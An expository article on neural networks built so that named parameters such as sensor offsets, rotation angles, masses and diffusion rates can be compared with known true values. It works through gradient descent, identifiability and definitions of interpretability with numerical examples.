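# Neural networks with learned parameters that can be checked against known values

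## What a checkable parameter is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Large networks have billions of parameters, and usually nobody can say what any single one stands for. But designers arrange the arithmetic of some networks so that one or a few parameters stand for something outside the network, such as the offset of a sensor, the orientation of a set of axes, the mass of a moving body, or the rate at which a chemical spreads. Anyone who already knows the real value can check how far the learned value is from it.

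### Weights, activations, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit with a single input x, a weight w and a bias b outputs max(0, wx + b).

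A network's parameters are its weights and biases, which change during training and stay fixed afterwards. A unit's activation is its output, which varies with the input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks work inside. In their account, the parameters, together with the nonlinear functions and the rest of the architecture, implement the mechanisms, which act on the activations.

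The training loss is one number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the examples, often the average squared difference between prediction and observation. Gradient descent is the usual way of making it smaller. The training program works out, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that parameter changes, and then moves the parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

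It repeats this many times, with the learning rate controlling the size of the steps.

A simple example is a thermometer that reads 1.5 degrees too high. The model is "reading = true temperature + c", and c starts at 0. The loss is (c − 1.5)², so the slope at the start is 2 × (0 − 1.5) = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, c moves to 0.3, then to 0.54, and every step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. After twenty steps, c is within 0.02 of the true value. Although this model is not a neural network, c is a checkable parameter because its learned value can be compared with the known error of 1.5 degrees.

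### Why an ordinary weight has no true value

It is tempting to ask the same of any weight: is it right? For an ordinary network the question has no answer, and a network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show why. Let it compute

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 2) − 1 × max(0, x + 1)

The table lists each unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, first as written above and then after two changes.

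| Setting | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | f(0) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −2, 3 | 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 4, −4, 1.5 | 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Rescaled, then units swapped | 1, 1, −1 | 4, −4, 1.5 | −1 | 3 |

Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weight and bias doubles its output, because max(0, 2z) equals 2 × max(0, z), and halving the outgoing weight undoes the doubling. Swapping the units only changes the order in which their outputs are added. So the three rows agree at every x, not just at the two in the table. If a network trained on data generated by the top row ended up at the bottom row, its predictions would be perfect, but its six parameters would be about 8.1 from the originals in straight-line distance. That distance would not measure any error in what the network learned. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, each with a continuous range of rescalings.

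These two operations are often the only sources of ambiguity, but not always. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of parameter settings that the function determines uniquely, apart from reordering and rescaling. It also shows that there are regions with further redundancy, even though no unit is superfluous.

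The function does constrain the parameters. In all three rows, the graph bends at x = 1 and its slope rises there by 6 (2 × 3, or 4 × 1.5). A designer could also remove the ambiguity with a convention, such as scaling every incoming weight to size one and sorting the units. The parameters would then usually be unique, but they would still not correspond to anything outside the network that could make them right or wrong. A designer has to build in that correspondence deliberately.

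### Structured models and two kinds of error

A structured model is a neural network whose form the designer has restricted so that some of its learned numbers have a stated meaning. Each of these numbers is a named parameter, like the c of the thermometer. A parameter's ground truth is its true value, known because someone set it in a simulation or measured it independently. Parameter error is the distance between the learned value and the ground truth, while prediction error is the distance between the network's outputs and the observed data.

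Gradient descent uses only the prediction error. The training program was never given the true offset; the thermometer's loss was (c − 1.5)² only because the readings were 1.5 too high. Comparing the learned offset with the true one is therefore useful, since a match would show little if the network had been given the answer during training.

It is also why the two errors can come apart. Say the experimenter took every reading on sunny afternoons, when the sun warmed the casing by another half a degree. Then c settles at 2.0, the predictions for sunny afternoons are excellent, and the offset is wrong by 0.5. Statisticians have known the general problem for a long time. Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in 2001: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a case from credit scoring,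 where Bruce Hoadley found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data. A good fit could not have told him which of them, if any, resembled the process behind the data. (Whether a given set of data can single out a named parameter at all is a matter for analysis, ideally before training.)

Sources of ground truth suit different purposes. In a simulator, a programmer sets a mass of 0.8 kilograms, generates trajectories and hides the mass from the training program. The true value is then known exactly, but the simulation includes only the effects that the programmer thought of. A laboratory calibration, such as comparing a thermometer with a reference instrument, measures a real object but has some uncertainty. If the calibration is accurate to 0.1 degrees, a parameter error of 0.03 degrees is not meaningfully better than one of 0.08.

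A hand-written program also provides known values, but these describe the network's computation rather than the world. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers who set the weights of a small network by hand, or compile a simple program into weights, so that they know in advance what each part does. The researchers then test their analysis tools on that network.

The literature blurs the distinction between learned parameters and activations, which change with the input. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function f_θ(x), where x is the input and past measurements have fixed the parameters θ. The thermometer's offset belongs to θ, so it has one learned value, one true value and one error. A network that reports the angle of a chair in a photograph produces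 a new number for each x. That number is an activation, even if it is named after a physical quantity, and judging it requires a distribution of errors over many photographs. Physicists sometimes call such outputs "latent parameters", which adds to the confusion. A network can report chair angles accurately on average without containing any single number worth checking, or learn the correct offset and still report chair angles badly.

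### Three claims behind the word "interpretable"

Someone who calls a structured model interpretable may mean that a parameter's learned value is correct, that the network uses the parameter to represent the quantity it is named after, or that a person understands the whole computation. Each claim needs different evidence.

Parameter error concerns whether the learned number is right, which has little to do with interpretability as many researchers use the word. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" only for a model's form. On their account, Newton's law of gravity is just as interpretable with a gravitational constant of 1.0 as with the correct 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, since a reader can see what the constant does in either case. They call tying learned values to outside knowledge "explainability", and they hold that it requires prior knowledge to compare against. A thermometer model that puts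 the offset at forty degrees is therefore interpretable in their sense, even though the offset is wrong.

A parameter can have the correct value even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the designer feeds c into another layer instead of adding it directly to the temperature, and starts c at 1.5, the value on the manufacturer's data sheet. During training, the weight on c shrinks to zero and a bias elsewhere learns the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to c is then also zero, so c stays at 1.5, with no parameter error and no effect on the predictions. The designer can test whether the network uses c by adding one degree to it after training and checking whether the predicted readings rise by one degree. Gambhir and colleagues give the same warning about probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe may recover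 the mass of a particle jet from a network that doesn't use it.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, criticized a version of this in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He objected to naming parts of a program after what its programmers hoped they would do, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage. McDermott argues there that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. He suggests calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, recounts another of his examples, a program that stored the fact that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND and looked unimpressive once he renamed STATE-OF-MIND to G1073.

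Named parameters can pass this test more easily than most things in AI, but they don't pass automatically. If the thermometer's c is renamed G0034, it still has a unit (degrees), a fixed place in an equation, a measurable effect when somebody changes it, and an outside value to compare it with. HAPPINESS had none of these. But if the designer has checked only that the code contains a variable called "offset", the label is as wishful as the ones from 1976. Wishful labels also appear in current work on language models, where researchers extract internal features and have software label them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose labels don't match what the features do, both when they activate and when an experimenter uses them to steer the model.

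Understanding the whole computation is far more demanding. Sharkey and colleagues define it as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that can be used to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with the network. A structured model may have one correct, properly used offset alongside a flexible (unrestricted) component with a million weights that nobody can interpret. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar point about physics-informed networks, which have known physical structure built in. These are harder to interpret than a simple formula with a few constants because they usually rely on flexible components too.

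### Where the older arguments fit

The complaint that "interpretable" means too many things goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton asked that anyone calling a model interpretable first fix a specific definition. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution.

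Simulatability is a strict form of understanding the whole computation. Decomposability is the closest to a named parameter, but Lipton distrusted it. He pointed out that the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk has a plain meaning, but can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency bears on whether a second training run would arrive at the same value, which may not be the true one. None of his three notions establishes that a value is correct. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study from early 2026, still sorts its models by Lipton's scheme, but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the path from input to output is open to inspection. That definition drops the part about training, which a designer of named parameters would most want to keep.

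In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) object that the informal definitions give a designer nothing to act on, and they propose a formal one. They call a function interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the input first and letting the user reason from there. By this definition, interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the user, and any function could in principle be interpretable given a suitable translation. Checking every input is infeasible, since even a grid of a hundred black-or-white pixels allows about 10³⁰ of them. But a named parameter is a small piece of such a translation ("this number is the offset, in degrees"), and that piece can be tested by itself when the true value is known.

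Rudin (2018) makes the main case for building meaning in from the start, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticized the practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argued that the explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. She wanted models "constrained in model form" from the outset, and her list of possible constraints includes physical ones taken from domain knowledge. Structured models fit that description well. Her argument shows that the formula given for such a model is the one it actually computes, but that formula can still contain a wrong constant. In her 2025 paper, Rudin states explicitly that a model can be interpretable without any causal meaning, and gives the example of a model that predicts future crimes from past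 ones.

Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, but people still disagree about this. In 2025 she limited the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting manhole fires in New York, and granted that very complex networks dominate vision and language. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, goes further and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design, citing interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. Gambhir and colleagues maintain that the trade-off is fundamental, because a restricted form can express fewer functions. For structured models the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Forcing a thermometer's error to be constant doesn't reduce accuracy if the error really is constant, but if the error grows with temperature, the restriction makes the predictions worse and more training can't fix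 them.

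## Building a network around a named parameter

A restriction such as keeping the thermometer's error constant takes effect before training begins. One can find out what a design ensures by filling its parameters with random numbers and checking which properties still hold. An architecture can fix where a number enters the calculation, its unit, the values it can take, and any relation between the outputs that holds for all of those values. It can't ensure that the learned value is correct, that the equation describes the real system, or that the data are informative enough to determine the value. If the network also has a flexible component, the architecture can't ensure that this component won't fit effects the parameter should account for.

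### A rotation and an offset, worked through

A camera hangs above a table and reports the positions of objects on it. The positions refer to the camera's own reference frame (an origin and a set of axes), and a robot beside the table uses a different one. Somebody has measured how the two are related: the camera's axes sit at 30 degrees to the robot's, and its origin lies at (2, −1) in the robot's frame. The network receives pairs of positions, x from the camera and y from the robot, but not those measurements. It computes

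f(x) = R(a)x + b

where b is the offset and R(a) is the matrix that turns a point by the angle a, with rows (cos a, −sin a) and (sin a, cos a). The named parameters are the angle and the two components of the offset.

The loss is half the average squared distance between f(x) and y. Suppose that the camera positions have zero mean and unit covariance, so that they centre on the origin and spread equally in all directions with a variance of one. Each prediction misses by (R(a) − R(a\*))x + (b − b\*), where the stars mark the true values. When this is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because x averages to zero. The rotation part averages to the sum of the squared entries of R(a) − R(a\*), which is 4(1 − cos(a − a\*)). So

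loss = ½|b − b\*|² + 2(1 − cos(a − a\*))

Training starts from a = 0 and b = (0, 0). The slope with respect to the angle is 2 sin(a − a\*) = 2 sin(−30°) = −1, and the slope with respect to the offset is b − b\* = (−2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the angle to 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and the offset to (0.2, −0.1).

| Steps | Angle (degrees) | Offset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
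| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2.77 |
| 1 | 5.7 | (0.20, −0.10) | 2.20 |
| 10 | 26.7 | (1.30, −0.65) | 0.31 |
| 20 | 29.6 | (1.76, −0.88) | 0.04 |
| 50 | 30.0 | (1.99, −0.99) | 0.0001 |

Each step removes a tenth of the offset error and, near the end of training, about a fifth of the angle error. The starting angle hardly matters. The slope of the loss is also zero at 210 degrees, directly opposite the true angle, but that point is a maximum, so a small change in the angle is enough for training to move away from it.

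If a free 2 by 2 matrix W replaces R(a), the rotation part of the loss becomes half the sum of the squared entries of W − R(30°). If W starts as the identity matrix, which corresponds to an angle of zero, one step gives a matrix with rows (0.987, −0.05) and (0.05, 0.987). This matrix turns points by 2.9 degrees and shrinks all lengths by 1.2 percent. If W starts with four zeros, one step gives exactly a tenth of R(30°), which turns points by the correct angle but shrinks all lengths to a tenth of their size. W ends up at R(30°) from either start, so with clean data the free matrix predicts just as well as R(a).

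The free matrix and the restricted network give different results when the true transformation isn't quite a rotation. If a slight fault makes the camera's second axis lean 5.7 degrees towards the first (a shear of 0.1), the free matrix can fit this perfectly. But the angle read from it is 30.0 degrees using the first column, 24.3 using the second, and 27.1 using the nearest pure rotation. The restricted network can't express a shear, so it settles at 27.1 degrees, which is wrong for both axes. R(a) ensures that the network's output is a rotation of its input, so the small leftover loss of 0.0025 is the only hint that the camera does something else.

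### From one frame to a robot arm

In three dimensions, a rotation matrix has nine entries but only three degrees of freedom. Designers usually store either three successive angles or a quaternion, four numbers that the program rescales to length one. For a rotation by an angle θ about a unit axis u, the quaternion is (cos(θ/2), u sin(θ/2)). Any three angles or any rescaled quaternion gives a proper rotation, without stretching or reflection.

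To compare a learned orientation with the true one, it is safer to measure the angle of the rotation that would carry one into the other than to compare the stored numbers directly, because different numbers can describe the same orientation. A quaternion and its negative describe the same rotation, and angles repeat every 360 degrees. If an orientation is stored as three successive angles and the middle turn is 90 degrees, the first and third turns are about the same line, so only their sum or difference matters. The three angles also specify an orientation only if the order of the turns is known.

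Forward kinematics calculates where a robot arm's hand is from the arm's joint angles and the geometry of its links. *Differentiable Forward Kinematics for TensorFlow 2* (Mölschl, Hollenstein and Piater, 2023) describes a library that makes this calculation differentiable, so it can be used with gradient descent. The library describes each link with six numbers, three for shifts along the axes and three for turns about them. It puts these into a 4 by 4 matrix for each link and multiplies the matrices along the arm. The numbers normally come from a file that describes the robot. If the file might be wrong, for example because somebody mounted a camera slightly out of place, the user can make that link's six numbers trainable.

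Mölschl and colleagues tried this on a chain of length four with one unknown link, starting all six of its values at zero. Using a single fixed setting of the joints, gradient descent recovered the values to within about 10⁻⁴ on each axis in under 3,000 steps. One setting was presumably enough because the hand's position and orientation supply six numbers, as many as the link has unknowns. The result is good evidence that the optimisation works, but weaker evidence about real robots, where several links may be slightly wrong at once and every measurement has noise.

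### Positive masses and positive energies

A mass has to be positive, but gradient descent on the mass itself can easily push it below zero. The usual remedy is to train an unrestricted number s and compute the mass as m = exp(s). A true mass of 0.8 kilograms then corresponds to s = −0.223. Equal changes in s change the mass by equal proportions, so raising s by 0.1 raises any mass by about 10.5 percent. Squaring an unrestricted number also prevents negative masses, but the slope of a square is zero at zero, so gradient descent can't move a mass that reaches exactly zero.

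The inertia matrix H of a robot arm determines its kinetic energy, ½vᵀHv, where v lists the joint velocities. This energy must be positive whenever the arm is moving, which positive entries in H do not guarantee. For example, if H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the velocities (1, −1) give an energy of −1. To guarantee positive energy, the network produces a Cholesky factor L, a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal, and the program computes H = LLᵀ. The energy is then half the squared length of Lᵀv, which is positive whenever v is nonzero.

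Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, built this into a model of robot dynamics. The torques on the joints are

torque = H(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q)

where q, q̇ and q̈ are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations. The first term is inertia, the second covers the forces that depend on velocity, and the third is gravity. The network takes in only the joint angles and produces L and g. The program derives c from H by the laws of Lagrangian mechanics, which obtain a system's motion from its kinetic and potential energy. So the design ensures positive kinetic energy and a fixed relation between the inertial and velocity terms, while leaving open how the inertia depends on the arm's posture.

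On a simulated arm with two joints, Lutter and colleagues trained the network on total torques while the arm wrote the letters a, d and e. The three terms it learned were close to the true ones, although the training data never listed them separately. The network's structure lets it separate them because only the gravity term remains when the arm stands still, and a change in acceleration at the same posture and speed affects only the inertial term. The curves of the learned terms match the known ones, but no single learned number in the network is a mass or a length. Even the entries of H are activations, since they change with the arm's posture.

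The physical arm in their experiments was a Barrett WAM, whose joints are driven by cables that stretch, an effect that rigid-body mechanics leaves out. On the movements used for training, an ordinary network tracked better than the Lagrangian one. When the experimenters sped up the same movements, the ordinary network's error grew much faster than the Lagrangian network's. Restricting a network to known physics helps most outside the training data, though it reduces accuracy on the training data if the physics is slightly wrong.

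*Floating-Base Deep Lagrangian Networks* (Schulze, Negri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Cholesky factor isn't enough for robots whose trunk isn't bolted down, such as quadrupeds and humanoids. Each of an object's three moments of inertia can be at most the sum of the other two, so no object has moments of 1, 1 and 3, even though all three are positive. This limit follows from how the moments are calculated. The moment about the x-axis adds up mass times (y² + z²), the moment about the y-axis mass times (x² + z²), and the moment about the z-axis mass times (x² + y²). The first two together exceed the third by twice the sum of mass times z², which can't be negative.

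The network satisfies this inequality by learning how the mass is spread out, as a covariance matrix Σ with a Cholesky-type factor. It then computes the rotational inertia as trace(Σ)I − Σ, where I is the identity matrix. The network is also built so that bending one leg doesn't change the inertia of another leg about its own joints. For a quadruped with 12 joints, these restrictions reduce the number of values to estimate from 324 to 106.

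Unlike the posture-dependent inertias, the robot's total mass is a named parameter, stored as one trainable number that the program squares. The mass used in the equations is slightly larger because the program adds a correction to keep it above a threshold set by the rest of the matrix. This threshold depends on posture, so the corrected mass does too, but the correction is tiny in most cases. With a margin of 5 kilograms above the threshold, it is about 7 grams plus a small constant.

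Schulze and colleagues also tested how such guarantees affect learning when the equations stay the same. In a standard simulator with 16 trainable numbers for each body of the robot, including its mass and inertia, they varied only how the program stored those numbers. On data from a simulated Go2 quadruped, the normalised test error was 0.029 with unrestricted numbers and 0.0006 with a storage scheme that allows only physically possible bodies. On a simulated Talos humanoid, results varied too much between repeated runs to rank the schemes clearly.

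On real robots, the simulator-based models did worse than most of the neural networks, probably because real motors and foot contacts have effects that the equations omit. On the two heaviest robots, which weigh 125 and 100 kilograms, these models' errors were about three times those of the best model. The reported results are torque errors, not learned masses. Comparing the learned mass with a reading from a scale would have been an easy and more direct test of a named parameter.

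### Weights that sum to one

Some named parameters are shares, such as the fractions of a mixture. The program can compute them by taking the absolute values of unrestricted numbers and dividing each by their sum, so that 3, −1 and 1 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Doubling the unrestricted numbers doesn't change the shares, so one should compare the shares with the true values, rather than the unrestricted numbers.

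In *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency*, Maia, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use such shares in what they call a physically recurrent neural network for composite materials. A full simulation computes the stress at many points in a small sample, then averages the stresses, weighting each point by the volume it represents. The network does the same with a handful of "fictitious material points". A linear layer converts the overall deformation into a local deformation at each point, a known material law computes the resulting stress, and a last layer combines the stresses using positive weights. The researchers compared versions with and without the rule that these weights sum to one.

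The rule generally improved predictions when data were scarce, and several versions got errors below 10 percent from two training curves. It could also be too strict. A version with a single normalised weight per point reached 13 percent error from one curve but improved only to around 12 percent with more data, while the errors of less restricted versions fell below 5 percent.

Another version ties the last layer to the first so that energy balances between the small and large scales and the material never creates energy. This thermodynamically consistent network predicted best overall, with errors below 10 percent after training on a single curve, but the stresses at its internal points did not resemble those in the full simulation. Two normalised versions without the energy guarantee were not trained on the average stress in the surrounding matrix material, but at best they matched it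 to within about 10 percent. Maia and colleagues conclude that thermodynamic consistency and agreement with the microscopic state are separate properties.

The study interprets the normalised weights as relative volume contributions, but they can't literally be shares of the whole volume. The simulated composite consists of a matrix and elastic fibres, while the networks contain only matrix points, and their weights still sum to one. The architecture ensures that the weights behave like shares, but someone must define what they are shares of before they can have true values.

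### Equations in the architecture and equations in the loss

Often the designer knows the whole equation except for a coefficient or two. Diffusion along a row of cells is a simple case. At every time step, each cell's new concentration is

new value = old value + k × (left neighbour − 2 × old value + right neighbour)

and k, which is proportional to the diffusion rate, is the only trainable number. With k = 0.2, the concentrations 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 become 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and with k = 0.3 they become 0, 3, 4, 3, 0. The total remains 10 in both cases. If the row closes into a ring, the total stays the same for every k and any number of steps, so an untrained network already conserves the chemical. It would also do so with k = −0.2, which gives 0, −2, 14, −2, 0, and the designer needs something like the exponential to exclude that.

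The alternative is to leave the network unrestricted and put the equation in the loss. A flexible network predicts the concentration u at any place and time, and the training program adds a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of (∂u/∂t − D ∂²u/∂x²)²

Training evaluates the penalty for violating the diffusion equation at a sample of places and times, and adjusts the diffusion rate D along with the network's weights. The designer doesn't need a method for solving the equation. A network with random weights would violate the equation badly, and training makes it hold only approximately, at the sampled points, to a degree that depends on the penalty's weight λ.

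Suppose the camera in the example has no shear but stretches all lengths by 10 percent. The designer uses a free matrix W and adds a penalty of λ/4 times the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, a sum that is zero only if W preserves lengths. With λ = 0, W stretches lengths by the full 10 percent. With λ = 1 it stretches them by 3.2 percent, and with λ = 10 by 0.5 percent. These last two results are compromises that match neither the camera nor a rotation. A network using R(a) would learn the angle of 30 degrees and leave the stretch as prediction error.

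In the row of cells, changing k after training changes every prediction, but in the penalised network, changing D after training has no effect on the predictions because D appears only in the loss. Checking D therefore tests an estimate made alongside the network, which may well be accurate but which the network doesn't use to make predictions.

One design can use both methods. Schulze and colleagues include two penalty terms in their loss function, but their architecture already ensures physical consistency. In their experiments, the penalties only made training faster.

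### Borrowing a formula and freeing its coefficients

A network can take its form from an equation without having any checkable parameters. The Rodrigues Network is a clear case, from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Rodrigues Network for Learning Robot Actions*. Its starting point is Rodrigues' formula for a rotation by an angle θ about a fixed axis. Every entry of the rotation matrix is a constant plus a multiple of cos θ plus a multiple of sin θ. The position and orientation of the next link of a robot are therefore those of the previous link, multiplied by

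A + B cos θ + C sin θ

where A, B and C are 4 by 4 matrices that depend only on the robot's geometry. The Rodrigues Network keeps this expression and makes all three matrices trainable. That gives 48 free numbers for a joint whose geometry takes at most eight: six for the fixed shift and turn between the links, and two for the direction of the axis.

In the simplest version, θ is the real joint angle and the inputs and outputs are real link positions, so the 48 numbers could still be compared with the robot's geometry. The full network replaces the joint angle with several learned features, does the same for the link positions, and mixes them through other kinds of layers. Real kinematics is still a special case of the basic operation, but nothing in training steers the network toward it, and there is no true value to compare with a trained weight in A.

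This design improves prediction. In a test of predicting the second half of a robot arm's movement from the first, the network's error in the position of the arm's end was 1.2 millimetres, compared with 2.9 millimetres for a Transformer, a standard general-purpose architecture. Its average success rate on five simulated manipulation tasks was 61 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best alternative. The formula evidently helps the network learn about jointed bodies, but these gains are not evidence that the weights describe the robot.

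### Algorithms unrolled into layers

The same thing can happen with a whole algorithm. Many algorithms repeat one step, and a designer can turn each repetition into a layer. LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, is the standard example. It derives from a method for describing a signal y as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary D. The method keeps a list z of how much of each pattern to use, and repeats

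z ← shrink(z + t × Dᵀ(y − Dz))

where t is a step size, and "shrink" moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and stops it there. Ten repetitions make ten layers. In the original method, the matrix that multiplies y and the one that multiplies z both come from the same D. LISTA learns the two matrices from data, and after training there may be no dictionary from which both would follow.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of interpretability in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. An architecture has generic algorithmic interpretability if the same description, such as "this network looks for a sparse combination of patterns", fits it whatever its parameters are. Specific algorithmic interpretability requires that the particular learned values correspond to particular operations. Ordinary training can preserve the generic kind and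 destroy the specific kind, a loss they call the algorithmic alignment gap. The Rodrigues Network has at most generic interpretability, while R(a) has the specific kind because each value of a gives a different, known rotation.

Their remedy is to start training from parameter values that carry out a known algorithm exactly, and then limit how far the parameters move. They tested this on images of textures, using the scattering transform as the algorithm. The transform filters an image with wavelets (small ripple-shaped filters, each with its own orientation and spacing), takes the size of each response, repeats these steps at coarser scales, and averages the results. The researchers wrote the wavelets into the filters of a trainable network and set all other connections between its channels to zero. During training, the filters and the permitted connections could change, and the loss included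 a penalty equal to λ times the distance from the starting values.

They also give a statistical reason for staying close. Under a stability condition, they prove a limit on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The limit is roughly proportional to the permitted distance divided by the square root of the number of training images, so four times as many images would allow about twice the distance for the same limit.

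The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after training on all available training data. The fixed version trains only a final classifier, and the random version has the same architecture as the fine-tuned version but starts from random filters.

| Dataset | Fixed wavelets | Random start | Wavelet start, no penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures in everyday photographs) | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
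| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500 (materials) | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| SuroTex (surface textures) | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The wavelet start improved accuracy on all four datasets, though by very little on SuroTex. It helped far more when training images were scarce. With eight or nine images per class on EuroSAT, it gave 64.8 percent accuracy, compared with 45.4 percent from a random start. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy on every dataset in the table. On MinC-2500, it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 percentage points to 3, but mostly by making the network fit its training images less well.

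The penalty kept the filters recognisable as wavelets. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether each filter's values still averaged to about zero, which they note is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a wavelet. The filters that started from random values failed this test. The typical fine-tuned filter did much better. The worst fine-tuned filters deteriorated as the training set grew, but the penalty limited this. Next, they fitted the closest wavelet of the original family to each filter. With λ = 1, the fitted orientations, frequencies and widths had hardly moved from their starting values. Without the penalty, they had shifted substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT.

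The filters may not have needed to be free. An earlier design, which keeps the wavelets fixed and learns only how to combine their responses, reached 69.6 percent on MinC-2500, well above any version in the table, but only 21.9 percent on DTD. In 2022, Shanel Gauthier and colleagues trained only the scale, orientation, frequency and aspect ratio of each wavelet. Every setting of these parameters gives a wavelet, just as every a gives a rotation, so no penalty is needed. Zhang and colleagues left this design out of their main comparison because they wanted to study networks with many more free parameters.

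Their distance also differs from parameter error because it measures how far the learned values are from a starting point that the designers chose. No texture has a "true" filter orientation of 45 degrees. Penalizing this distance is reasonable for weights without a ground truth, since it keeps them near a known algorithm, but it can pull a named parameter away from its true value. Suppose the thermometer's true offset is 1.5, its starting value is 0, and the loss is (c − 1.5)² + λc². Training then settles at c = 1.5/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for λ = 1, half the true value.

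## Finding out whether the data can fix the parameter

Gradient descent gives each parameter a value even when other values would fit the data equally well. Suppose the designer of the thermometer model splits the offset into two parameters, c₁ for the sensor's own error and c₂ for the warmth of its casing. The model is now "reading = true temperature + c₁ + c₂", and the true values are 1.2 and 0.3 degrees. If both parameters start at 0, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step, and both end at 0.75. If c₁ starts at 1 and c₂ at 0, they end at 1.25 and 0.25. The predictions are perfect in both cases. More readings or longer training wouldn't bring the parameters closer to their true values, because the readings depend only on the sum.

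A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would leave only one possible value for it. It is practically identifiable if the noisy data at hand narrow it down to a usefully small range. Structural identifiability depends on the equation and on which quantities the experimenter can measure and vary, so a designer can check it before collecting any data. Practical identifiability also depends on the noise, the number of observations and the conditions they cover, so the estimate of a structurally identifiable parameter can easily be badly wrong.

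The simplest check is to look for different parameter values that give exactly the same outputs. For a small model, you can do this by hand.

### A camera on a turning arm

The camera in the earlier example hung still above its table. Now somebody mounts it on an arm that turns about a pivot, and a sensor reports the arm's angle q. The network converts a position x from the camera's frame to the arm's frame, and from there to the robot's frame:

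y = R(a₂ + q)(R(a₁)x + b₁) + b₂

Here a₁ and b₁ are the camera's orientation and position on the arm, b₂ is the position of the pivot, and a₂ is the direction of the arm's axes when the sensor reads zero. That makes six unknown numbers, since b₁ and b₂ have two components each. Multiplying out gives

y = R(a₁ + a₂ + q)x + R(a₂ + q)b₁ + b₂

If the arm stays at q = 0, the data determine only three numbers out of six: the angle a₁ + a₂ and the two components of the displacement R(a₂)b₁ + b₂. If the arm turns, the term with b₁ rotates while b₂ stays fixed, so the data determine five numbers: a₁ + a₂, the two components of R(a₂)b₁, and the two components of b₂.

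The table compares the true values with two other settings. The last two columns give the camera's position in the robot's frame.

| Setting | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Camera at q = 0° | Camera at q = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −60° | 90° | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Wrong pivot | 30° | 0° | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Turned axes | 30° | 0° | (0, 1) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |

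The setting with the wrong pivot fits perfectly until the arm moves, because the camera moves on a circle around the pivot and a single point doesn't determine a circle. The setting with turned axes fits at every angle, because adding any angle d to a₂, subtracting it from a₁ and rotating b₁ by −d leaves every output unchanged. In the table, d is −90 degrees.

The remaining freedom is the choice of middle frame. Choosing different axes on the arm changes a₁, a₂ and b₁ without moving the camera or the pivot. No choice of axes is more correct than another, so recordings from this camera can't determine which to use. The designer has to adopt a convention, such as a₂ = 0, or align the learned frame with the true one before measuring parameter error.

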